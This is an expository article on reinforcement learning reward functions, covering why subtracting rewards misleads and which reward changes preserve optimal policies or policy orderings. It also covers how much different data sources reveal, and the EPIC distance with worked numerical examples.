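# Distances between reward functions: measures that depend on how the reward will be used, and measures that do not

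## Reward functions and why subtracting them misleads

In reinforcement learning, a reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step an agent takes. The agent, which might be a program, a robot or a chatbot in training, tries to maximize the total. The rule is easy to write for a game, where the score can serve as the reward, but harder for most other tasks. Even putting a peg in a hole using only camera images usually requires a reward learned from data, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

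The target reward is the one people actually want, but usually nobody can write it down, so the agent gets a substitute. Researchers have developed two families of distances to measure how far the substitute is from the target. General-purpose distances, such as EPIC, DARD and STARC, use the same measure whatever the reward is for. Application-aware distances measure the loss that the substitute causes in a stated task, such as planning in a new environment. Both families rely on the same few definitions, and both exist because the obvious measure, subtracting one reward from the other, is badly misleading.

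### States, actions and returns

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives a small example. An agent travels along a road with three lanes and meets a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing. A state is a lane together with what the agent meets there, so there are twelve states. At each step the agent takes one of three actions: go left, keep to the lane or go right. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action, so an attempt to go left may sometimes fail. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects those probabilities. A start distribution fixes where the agent begins, here a single state, and the horizon fixes how long the run lasts, here five steps. The reward comes from a person named Alice, who values a ball at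 0.7, a square at 0.1, a triangle at 0.2 and an empty stretch at zero.

Many papers set no horizon, so the run never ends. To keep the total reward finite, they multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

A policy π is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Following it produces a trajectory ξ, one path through states and actions, and the return of that path is the sum of its rewards:

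G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

On the road there is no discount, so an agent that meets a ball, nothing, a triangle, a ball and a square has a return of 0.7 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.7. The transitions are random, and often the policy is too, so we choose between policies by their expected return, J(π), which is the average of the return G over the trajectories that π produces. An optimal policy has the highest J.

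Regret is the expected return lost by following one policy instead of a better one. If the best policy on Alice's road averages 1.7 and another averages 1.2, the second has a regret of 0.5. The case that matters most here is an agent that optimises a substitute R̂ while the target is R. Write J(π; R) for the expected return of π under R. The regret is then

J(best policy for R; R) − J(best policy for R̂; R).

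The target R does the scoring in both terms. How well the agent does by the lights of R̂ plays no part.

### Where substitute rewards come from

People can write a substitute by hand, but reward learning infers one from data, mostly of two sorts. With demonstrations, an algorithm watches somebody do the task and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be optimal, or close to it. This is inverse reinforcement learning. With comparisons, a person looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the common recipe: fit a neural network that predicts the person's choices, then infer a reward from that network. The usual model of choice, Bradley–Terry–Luce, says that a person picks the first trajectory with probability

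e^G(ξ₁) / (e^G(ξ₁) + e^G(ξ₂)).

If two trajectories have returns of 1.7 and 1.2, the one with the higher return has a 62% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, is one of the methods that learn a reward function from such preferences.

A learned reward function usually differs from the target for several reasons. The most obvious is bad data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that human feedback may be noisy, inconsistent, or dependent on context.

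A deeper problem is that no data contain rewards directly. Every method has to assume some link between what people want and what they do or say, and that assumption is never quite right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, observe that the usual models of a demonstrator, such as one who acts optimally or one who makes random errors in a regular pattern, are much simpler than real human behaviour. An essay on the same research programme, *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, gives the example of an algorithm that assumes the demonstrator discounts the future at a constant rate when the demonstrator does not.

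*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, starts from the observation that several rewards may fit the data equally well, even with the right model and unlimited data. A learning algorithm picks one of the rewards that fit (the feasible set), but the target may be a different one in that set.

If the assumed link between comparisons and reward is wrong, the learned reward can lead to a very bad policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with three states, where the rewards per step are 0 in state 1, −1 in state 2 and M in state 3. An agent that tries to leave state 1 reaches state 2 with probability ε. From there it can move to state 3, and then back to state 1. The best policy keeps moving and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. Suppose the comparisons reflect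 each state's long-run value, including what the state leads to. The learned reward then equals that value, up to a constant. State 2 has a high learned reward because it leads to state 3, and once M is large enough, the policy that maximises the learned reward stays in state 2 forever. With ε = 0.1 and M = 2, that policy averages −1 per step, the worst possible result, while the best policy averages about 0.08.

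### Metrics, pseudometrics and premetrics

In the strict sense, a distance is a metric, though the word is also used more loosely. A metric d gives every pair of things a number that is never negative and is zero exactly when the two are the same. It is symmetric, d(x, y) = d(y, x), and it obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which means that going through a third point can't be shorter than going direct. Straight-line distance between points on a map is a metric.

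A pseudometric has all the properties of a metric, except that two different things may be at distance zero. The difference in height between people is a pseudometric, because two different people can be the same height.

A premetric only has to be non-negative, and zero from a thing to itself. Rail fares are a good example. Calder (2025), in *‘Splitting tickets’ can halve the cost of Christmas train trips*, found that an "anytime" ticket from London Paddington to Bristol was £137.50, while one ticket to Didcot Parkway and another from there to Bristol came to £91 in total. The train only had to stop at Didcot. The direct fare is higher than the sum of the two legs, which no metric or pseudometric allows.

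For rewards, Gleave and colleagues argue that a pseudometric is usually the best choice. Two reward functions can assign different numbers and still specify the same task, in which case the distance between them should be zero. The triangle inequality also helps when the target reward is hard to evaluate. Researchers can build a stand-in once, within some small distance δ of the target, and compare every new reward with the stand-in alone. A new reward's distance from the target is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus δ. A premetric doesn't guarantee this bound because it need not satisfy the triangle inequality. Lazzati and Metelli nevertheless use premetrics, which suit losses because using one reward in place of another may cause a larger loss than the reverse swap.

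### What goes wrong with subtraction

The L2 distance treats each reward function as a list of numbers, subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. It is a proper metric when the lists are finite, but the result has little to do with behaviour.

When an agent makes a single choice among three actions, a reward function is just three numbers, such as R = (1, 0, 0). A policy that takes the first action with probability p has an expected return of p under R and 100p under 100R = (100, 0, 0). Both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and an agent that optimises one behaves exactly like an agent that optimises the other, yet the L2 distance between the rewards is 99. This distance grows without limit as the scaling factor increases.

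A worse failure is that the L2 distance can be small between rewards that favor opposite policies. With ε = 0.01, the rewards εR = (0.01, 0, 0) and −εR = (−0.01, 0, 0) give expected returns of 0.01p and −0.01p, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. Their L2 distance is only 0.02, and shrinking ε makes it arbitrarily small. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives both constructions for rewards in general; the second requires only that R is not constant.

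Summing absolute differences, or taking the largest one, fails in the same way as summing squared differences. Under any norm, meaning any standard way of assigning a length to a list of numbers, the distance between R and cR is |c − 1| times the length of R, and the distance between εR and −εR is 2ε times that length.

A small difference between two rewards does limit the loss from optimising the wrong one. If they never differ by more than δ on any step, then the expected return of any policy differs by at most δ/(1 − γ) between them, and the regret from optimising the wrong one is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). But this regret is measured in the units of the target reward, which are arbitrary. With target εR and substitute −εR, the regret is only 0.01, but that is all there was to gain.

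*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders measures of reward error from weak to strong. The weakest requires only that the best action be the same, and the strongest, which are norms, require the whole reward to match. But a norm guarantees the same behaviour only when the distance is zero. Two rewards 0.02 apart can lead to opposite behaviour, and two rewards 99 apart can lead to identical behaviour. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* still uses subtraction, measuring misalignment as the absolute difference between the two rewards, averaged over the states and actions that a policy visits. Even with this weighting, multiplying the substitute reward by 100 changes the score without changing the optimal policy.

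Dividing each reward function by its length before subtracting would remove differences due only to scale. But other changes to a reward function also leave behaviour unchanged, and rescaling doesn't remove the differences they create.

### Testing a reward without a distance

One could check the learned reward against data that the algorithm has not seen, instead of computing a distance. If the data are a person's comparisons of trajectories, one can hold some back and count how often the learned reward gives the higher return to the trajectory the person chose. This test is simple, takes few resources, and does not require knowing the target reward.

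Test accuracy can mislead once an agent starts to optimise the learned reward. Suppose the target is (1, 0, 0) and every comparison, in training and in the test, is between the first action and the second, because nobody had tried the third. A learned reward of (1, 0, 5) scores 100% on the test, but an agent that optimises it takes the third action every time and gets a target reward of 0. Skalse and colleagues point out that optimisation always causes a shift of this kind, because the agent moves away from the data on which the reward proved accurate, and the reward may no longer match the target there. The size of the problem depends on which features the learned reward relies on. Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use people's stated reasons for their choices to steer the reward away from spurious features. They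 report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods under shifted data, and twice the performance from policies in new tasks.

The other test is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how well it does. This has been the usual practice, and it measures something people care about, but it takes a lot of resources. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rejects it because, in environments with long tasks and continuous states, training any policy is resource-intensive and finding an optimal one is intractable. It instead compares how the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories.

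When an agent trained on a learned reward performs badly, the reward may be wrong, or the training algorithm may have failed to optimise it. An agent can also perform well even though its learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who ranks three places in the order X, Y, Z, and an agent that learns the order X, Z, Y. The agent correctly goes to X, so the error goes undetected. If X later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to Z, the place the user likes least.

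McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found another way that a flawed reward can pass evaluation. Researchers often judge a reward by the policy they trained alongside it, while the reward was still changing. Some rewards that pass this test can't train a new policy from scratch. The paper's remedy is more retraining, which further increases the computation needed for evaluation. For somebody who needs one policy in one known environment, training that policy successfully may well be enough evidence that the reward works. It is much weaker evidence for any other use of the reward, and Skalse and colleagues add that a purely empirical test can't be used in a proof.

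Computing a distance from the two rewards requires no training run, but it does require the target reward or something close to it. Benchmarks can provide the target, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances for datasets that contain the true rewards. Outside benchmarks, the target is rarely available. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another in that case, reasoning that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right if different methods produced it.

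### Two rewards for three actions

An appendix by Lazzati and Metelli contains an example small enough to work out by hand under any measure. There is one state, one step and a choice among three actions. One reward is (1, 0, 0) and the other is (1 − Δ, 1, 0), where Δ is a gap that can be large or small. Setting Δ to 0.1 gives

A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0.9, 1, 0).

Under A the first action is best. Under B the second is best, with the first close behind.

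The L2 distance between A and B is √(0.1² + 1²), or about 1.005. The distance from A to (0, 0, 0), which gives every action the same reward, is exactly 1, so by subtraction A is slightly closer to (0, 0, 0) than to B.

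## When two rewards count as the same for a purpose

If distance is measured by subtracting one reward from the other, two rewards are at distance zero only when all their numbers match. A pseudometric can also assign distance zero to rewards that differ, and its designer has to choose which ones. That choice depends on what the reward is for. Compare A = (1, 0, 0) with (1, 0.5, 0). Both rank the first action highest, so an agent that only needs the best action can use either. But if the first action becomes unavailable, the agent should take the second action under (1, 0.5, 0), while under A it can take either of the other two. The distance between these rewards should therefore be zero if they are only used to pick the best action, but not if they are also used to choose a fallback.

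### Changes that leave the best policy alone

The simplest change that doesn't affect the choice between policies is positive linear scaling, R₂ = cR₁ for some constant c > 0, such as turning (1, 0, 0) into (100, 0, 0). It preserves the order of policies, but it can affect other decisions, such as whether to run the agent at all. If running the agent costs 1, a policy with a return of 0.6 isn't worth running, but tripling the reward raises its return to 1.8 and makes it look worthwhile.

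Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a less obvious change in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Designers often add bonuses for progress so that an agent learns faster, and the bonuses can change what the agent ends up doing. Potential shaping avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for any state where the run ends, and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

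Suppose an agent can finish at once for a reward of 5, or step into a hall for 0 and finish from there for 10. With γ = 0.9, the return is 5 for finishing at once and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for going through the hall. Adding a potential of 2 at the start and 6 in the hall changes the reward for entering the hall to 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, for finishing from the hall to 10 − 6 = 4, and for finishing at once to 5 − 2 = 3. The return through the hall is now 3.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7, and the return for finishing at once is 3. Both have fallen by 2, the potential of the start. The same happens on every route, because each later state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and the two amounts cancel after discounting. Yet the L2 distance between the old and new rewards, over these three steps, is about 7.2.

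A bonus that doesn't come from a potential has no such guarantee. If the designer adds a reward of 3 for every entry into the hall, and the agent can walk back out without penalty, then entering once and finishing returns 3 + 9 = 12. Walking in and out forever returns 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the best policy never finishes. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential. They also prove a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling may change which policy is optimal. Adding a constant to every step is a case of shaping in a discounted run that never ends, but here the agent chooses when to end, so a constant can change the optimal policy. If the designer subtracts 10 from every step of the original reward, finishing at once returns −5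 and going through the hall returns −10, so finishing at once becomes the better choice.

Knowing the transition probabilities makes more changes safe. A reward may depend on where an action leads, but expected return depends only on the average over the possible next states. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues use the name S′-redistribution for any change that preserves this average for every state and action:

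E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)], where S′ is the random next state.

On the three-lane road, suppose an attempt to go left succeeds 80% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, which averages 0.8. A reward of 0 for success and 4 for failure also averages 0.8, so the same policies remain best even though only failure is now rewarded. Transitions that can't happen can have any reward without changing which policies are best.

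The widest class, optimality-preserving transformations, requires only that the same actions stay optimal. R₂ is an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁. Here Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under the new reward. The old optimal actions must reach it, and the others must fall short, by however much. With a single choice and nothing afterwards, this just means that the same actions come top. So (7, 6.9, −100) is an optimality-preserving transformation of A, with Ψ = 7. B = (0.9, 1, 0) is not, since its best action is the second. Scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution are all special cases.

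### Ordering every policy

Preserving the best policy may not be enough, because training often stops at a policy that is decent rather than optimal, and how the reward ranks the decent policies then matters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* left open which changes to the reward preserve the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for given transition probabilities and a given discount, two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive linear scaling turns one into the other.

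The expected return of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weight on each transition is how often the policy makes it, with later visits discounted. Expected return is therefore a linear function of these frequencies. Two linear functions rank all the available frequencies the same way only if, on those frequencies, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling accounts for the multiple, and shaping and S′-redistribution account for all other differences between rewards that rank policies the same way.

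In the three-action choice, a reward orders policies as A does exactly when it has the form (c + k, k, k) with c > 0. The reward (1, 0.5, 0) has the same best action as A but not this form, so it orders some policies differently. For example, always taking the second action returns 0 under A and 0.5 under (1, 0.5, 0), while taking the first action a quarter of the time and the third otherwise returns 0.25 under both.

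Two rewards that rank three actions in the same order can still rank policies differently. Both (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0) put the actions in the order first, second, third. A policy that chooses the first action 70% of the time and the third otherwise has a return of 0.7 under either reward. This is better than always choosing the second action under the first reward, where that returns 0.5, but worse under the second, where it returns 0.9. Because policies can randomise, an ordering of all policies also depends on how much better one action is than another.

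### Ambiguity and tolerance

Skalse and colleagues model both data sources and applications as functions of the reward. A data source is a function f, where f(R) is what one could learn about the reward R from unlimited data of that kind. For inverse reinforcement learning, f(R) is the demonstrator's policy. An application is a function g, where g(R) is what one wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy.

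Let R be the target. With unlimited data and a correct model of where the data come from, a sensible algorithm settles on some reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R). All the rewards that pass this test make up the feasible set, and its extent is the ambiguity of the data. For the application, R′ is good enough whenever g(R′) = g(R), and the rewards that pass this test are the ones the application tolerates. The data suffice if the feasible set lies inside the tolerated set, whatever the target is:

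f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R), for all rewards R and R′.

Suppose a demonstrator always takes the first of three actions, and we know that this is the demonstrator's only optimal action. Any reward that is higher for the first action than for either of the others fits. Knowing this is enough to choose among the same three actions, but it tells us nothing about how to choose between the second and the third, since the fitting rewards include (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5), which rank them in opposite orders.

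Processing the data can't reduce its ambiguity, because anything computed from f(R) is at least as ambiguous as f(R). No method can therefore recover a full ranking of policies from data that doesn't determine it. Adding another kind of data can help if each kind resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. For example, Q-values, which give the expected return from taking a given action now and following a given policy afterwards, rule out shaping but not S′-redistribution. The returns of whole episodes rule out S′-redistribution but not all shaping. Within a single environment, though, most sources have similar ambiguity, so Skalse and colleagues suggest gathering data from several environments instead.

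### How much each kind of data reveals

Optimal demonstrations determine the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations, but only if the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the optimal actions when several tie. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions tie. Optimal demonstrations are therefore enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, but Skalse and Abate show that they are not in general enough to order all policies, unless the environment has just one state and two actions.

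A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more, as long as costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to

e^(βQ(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then acting optimally, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, a demonstrator whose reward is A takes the second action 21% of the time. One whose reward is (1, 0.5, 0) takes it 31% of the time. An optimal demonstrator would take the first action in both cases, and we couldn't tell the two rewards apart. Boltzmann frequencies leave only shaping and S′-redistribution open, so they fix the order of all policies. The other standard model of an imperfect demonstrator, maximum causal entropy, trades return against randomness and has exactly the same ambiguity.

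Comparisons between trajectories follow a similar pattern. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often a person prefers one trajectory reveals the difference between the two returns. If the person compares whole trajectories from the start, the data leave open only shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, along with the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach. If the person also compares fragments of any length, including an empty one, then the data fix the reward of every possible transition. Someone who prefers a single step to an empty clip 73% of the time must, with β = 1, give that step a reward of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. (It's hard to imagine asking anyone that question, so this is more of an upper limit on what comparisons could reveal.)

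Comparisons from a person who never errs can be too ambiguous even for computing an optimal policy. Suppose a task has a good, a middling and a bad ending, worth 1, x and 0. The person ranks them in that order whether x is 0.5 or 0.9. The agent must choose between an action that always brings the middling ending and one that brings the good ending 70% of the time and the bad one otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.7 on average, so it is the better choice if x is 0.5 and the worse one if x is 0.9, but no number of error-free comparisons of the endings reveals x. A person who errs as Bradley–Terry assumes would choose the good ending over the middling one 62% of the time if x is 0.5 and 52% of the time if x is 0.9, so the frequency of their choices would reveal x. Asking an error-free person to compare gambles would also settle which action is better.

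Errors help only when they follow the assumed formula exactly and labellers compare each pair often enough to estimate the frequencies, so there is no reason here to look for careless labellers. If people erred 10% of the time regardless of the size of the gap, the frequencies would show only the ranking.

The table gives the results for one fixed environment in which the agent can reach every state.

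| What one observes or computes | Changes to the reward that don't affect it | Fixes the optimal policies? | Fixes the order of all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any change on impossible transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | The same, plus shaping with equal potentials at all starting states | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy policy | Shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
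| Order of all policies | Shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal policy, with all tied actions shown | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes | Only with one state and two actions |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and any change on impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and the zeros | Not always | Not always |

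### Using the reward in a different environment

The table assumes that the reward is used in the environment where it was learned. If the reward must also work in a second environment, the only acceptable changes are those that are harmless in both.

In the earlier example, an attempt to move left succeeds 80% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A reward of −99 for success and 400 for failure has the same average, 0.8, so the two rewards differ by S′-redistribution. If the success rate drops to 79%, the original reward averages 0.79 and the other averages 5.79. Other pairs of numbers that average 0.8 at the old success rate could make the new average anything. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, even slightly, rewards that fit the old data can have any average in the new environment. This holds for any data source that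 can't distinguish between rewards that differ by S′-redistribution, including optimal and Boltzmann demonstrations.

This result is a worst case. An algorithm that favours small numbers would be unlikely to choose −99 and 400, but its bias would rule them out, not the data. The result also requires the reward to depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, S′-redistribution changes nothing, but restricting rewards in this way assumes that people don't care where the action leads.

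Changing the discount causes similar trouble, because potential shaping terms cancel only at the discount used to construct them. In the hall example, if the start's potential stays at 2 and the hall's is set to −40, entering the hall gives a reward of −38, finishing from it gives 50, and finishing at once gives 3. At γ = 0.9, the return is 7 through the hall and 3 for finishing at once, as before. At γ = 0.8, the returns are 2 and 3, so finishing at once is better, whereas under the original reward going through the hall is still better, with a return of 8 compared with 5.

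Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps ahead the weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better than discounting at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym where buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile beforehand, at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and they would rather go home. A naïve person buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't buy.

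For noisy versions of both people, the paper shows that even unlimited demonstrations can't distinguish rewards that differ by a form of potential shaping adapted to the discounting. In nearly any environment where every run ends, the demonstrations therefore can't determine the best policy for an agent that discounts at a constant rate γ, unless the person's discount over the first step equals γ. For k = 1, that means γ = 0.5.

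### Almost sufficient data

A single pair of rewards can make data insufficient, even if using the wrong one loses very little. Suppose the data leave only rewards of the form (1, x, 0), with x between 0.99 and 0.999, and the application is to pick an action. The first action is best under all of them, so the data suffice. If the data also leave (0.999, 1, 0), under which the second action is best, they no longer suffice, although an agent that uses the wrong candidate loses at most 0.01. The data would also be insufficient if the extra candidate were (0, 1, 0), but then an agent that took the first action could lose the entire reward of 1.

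Allowing a small loss doesn't repair the definition, because rewards that count as the same have to form separate groups, and small losses don't sort rewards into groups. If two rewards count as the same when using either in place of the other loses at most 0.01, then (1, 0.99, 0) counts as the same as (0.99, 1, 0), and (0.99, 1, 0) counts as the same as (0, 1, 0), because both rank the second action highest. But (1, 0.99, 0) doesn't count as the same as (0, 1, 0), because if the target is (0, 1, 0), an agent that uses (1, 0.99, 0) takes the first action and loses 1.

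Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an equivalence relation can't distinguish small errors from large ones, so they propose a graded measure of ambiguity, the diameter. It is the largest distance (strictly, the supremum) between two rewards that fit the same data. For Boltzmann demonstrations, with the distance they use, the diameter is zero in the original environment. After any change in the transition probabilities, it rises to the maximum possible value, because pairs like −99 and 400 are still in the feasible set. The diameter requires a distance between rewards. One way to get one is canonicalisation, which removes differences such as shaping before comparing the rewards, and the other is to measure the loss in the application itself.

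## EPIC and DARD: comparing rewards without training a policy

Canonicalisation replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that count as the same. Rewards that differ only by shaping become identical, so any ordinary distance between them is zero. Gleave and colleagues introduced the first distance of this kind, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in 2020. EPIC treats two rewards as the same if they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling, the changes that preserve the best policy whatever the environment's dynamics.

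### Removing the shaping

Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, by a random action, to a random next state. "Random" here refers to two distributions that the user picks, one over actions and one over states. The next state doesn't depend on the action, or on what the environment allows. Let m̄ be the average of m(s) over all states. The canonical form of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

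A potential Φ lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s). It therefore lowers m(s) by the same amount, and subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The potential also raises every reward for entering s′ by γΦ(s′) and lowers γm(s′) by the same amount, so adding γm(s′) cancels that change too. The last term removes the constant that remains.

Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, X and Y, with γ = 0.9, and the reward depends only on where a step starts and ends. The original reward is 1 for going from X to Y and 0 otherwise. The shaped reward adds a potential of 10 in room Y.

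| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 1 | 10 | 0.275 |
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.275 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | 0.225 |
| Y to Y | 0 | −1 | −0.225 |

If both rooms are equally likely, the average reward for leaving X is 0.5 before shaping and 5 after. For Y, the averages are 0 and −5.5. The corrections are very different, but they produce the same four corrected rewards.

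The formula does not use the transition probabilities, so the canonical form stays the same when the environment changes. However, computing it requires a reward for every pair of states, including pairs that no agent could move between.

The distributions over states and actions should be broad, because with a narrow one a single wrong reward can distort the whole canonical form. With ten equally likely states, four equally likely actions and γ = 0.9, an error of 1 in one transition's reward changes the correction to any reward by at most 0.027.

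### Measuring what is left

The canonical form still depends on the scale of the reward. EPIC removes the scale by using the Pearson correlation ρ, which is 1 when one set of numbers is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, −1 when it is a negative multiple plus a constant, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. The Pearson distance turns this into

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

D is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The square root makes the triangle inequality hold. If we shift and rescale each canonical reward to have mean 0 and average square 1, D is half the straight-line distance between them.

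The correlation is computed over transitions drawn from a coverage distribution, which the user also chooses. A common choice is the distribution of transitions that an agent makes when it acts at random.

### The three-action example

With a single state, m(s), m(s′) and m̄ are all the same number, the mean reward. Canonicalising therefore just subtracts the mean. If all three actions are equally likely, A = (1, 0, 0) has a mean of 0.333 and B = (0.9, 1, 0) has a mean of 0.633, so their canonical forms are

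C(A) = (0.667, −0.333, −0.333) and C(B) = (0.267, 0.367, −0.633).

Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.267. Their Euclidean lengths are 0.816 and 0.779, so the correlation is 0.267/(0.816 × 0.779), or about 0.42. The EPIC distance is therefore √(0.58/2), or about 0.54. A is only 0.26 from (1, 0.5, 0), which has the same best action as A.

The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, as it must for a pseudometric, but the losses differ. When A is the target, an agent that optimises B takes the second action and loses the entire reward of 1, whereas an agent that optimises A loses only 0.1 when B is the target.

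The distance depends strongly on the coverage distribution. If it contains only the first and third actions, A gives (1, 0) and B gives (0.9, 0), which are perfectly correlated, so the distance is 0. If it contains only the first and second, A gives (1, 0) and B gives (0.9, 1), and the distance is 1. If it contains only the second and third, A is constant and the correlation is undefined. The correlation with the reward (0, 0, 0) is undefined for the same reason, so EPIC in this form can't compare any reward with one that is the same for every action.

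### Estimating the distance by sampling

Averaging over all pairs of states is impractical in a large environment, so Gleave and colleagues use samples. They draw a batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and use a second batch, of states and actions, to estimate m(s) and m(s′) for each transition. They leave out m̄ because adding a constant doesn't affect the correlation.

The number of reward evaluations is roughly the product of the two batch sizes. Two batches of 32,768 samples require about 1.07 billion evaluations, none of which involves training a policy. With batches of that size, 25 comparisons in a simple task called PointMass took just under two hours. With 4,096 samples in each batch, they took 17 seconds, and the 95% confidence intervals were still no wider than about 0.023. Training policies on the same rewards would have taken over four hours.

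In most of these experiments the coverage distribution came from running a policy, so the next state depended on the current one. Skalse and colleagues point out that some of EPIC's theoretical results hold only if the coverage distribution draws the two states independently, as the canonical form does.

### The regret bound

A small EPIC distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward. If R is the target and R̂ the substitute, the regret is at most

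16K‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the target reward over the coverage distribution. The number K measures how badly that distribution under-represents the transitions that matter. It has to be large enough that K times the coverage probability of any transition is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. If the coverage distribution is missing a transition that one of the policies makes, no K is large enough and there is no bound.

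In the three-action example, K is 3, because an optimal policy takes one action with certainty and that action has a coverage probability of one third. The root mean square of A is 0.577, and we can set γ to 0 because there is only one decision. The bound is then 16 × 3 × 0.577 × 0.54, or about 15, while the largest possible loss is 1.

The bound is looser in larger environments. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 12² × 3 = 432 for the road with twelve states and three actions. With a discount of 0.9 and Alice's rewards, no policy on the road can lose more than 7, so the bound is informative only when it is below 7. With K at 432, that requires an EPIC distance under about 0.0003. On broad coverage, Gleave and colleagues measured no distance close to that small for a learned reward. The bound therefore mainly guarantees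 that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, and experiments are needed to determine whether a distance of 0.05 is good or bad.

The bound applies in any environment with the same states, actions and discount, including untested ones, provided the coverage distribution includes the transitions the optimal policies make there. This generality can be useful. In a 3×3 gridworld, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards, Path and Cliff, which have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour, accepting a penalty of 1 to stay away from a drop with a penalty of 4. Training policies in the version without slipping would suggest the rewards are equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

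The same generality means that a large distance need not imply any regret. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, and the reward depends only on the states, then every policy has the same return, so optimizing the wrong reward causes no regret. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance between rewards can give a lower bound on regret in every environment.

### How EPIC performed against two simpler distances

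No directly comparable method existed in 2020, so Gleave and colleagues devised two. One is Episode Return Correlation (ERC), the Pearson distance between the returns of whole episodes under the two rewards. It doesn't canonicalise the rewards, because shaping shifts every return by the same amount if all episodes start in the same state and either end in the same state or never end. This fails when episodes can start in different states. If we add a very large potential at one starting state to both rewards, it dominates the returns and the ERC distance approaches 0. If we add it to one reward and subtract it from the other, the distance approaches 1.

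Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches all the versions of one reward that differ from it by shaping and scaling, and finds the smallest distance to the other reward, measured by subtracting one from the other. It then divides this by the distance that the same search gives for a reward of zero. NPEC is only a premetric, since swapping the rewards can change the result. Finding the closest version usually takes gradient descent, which may stop before reaching it.

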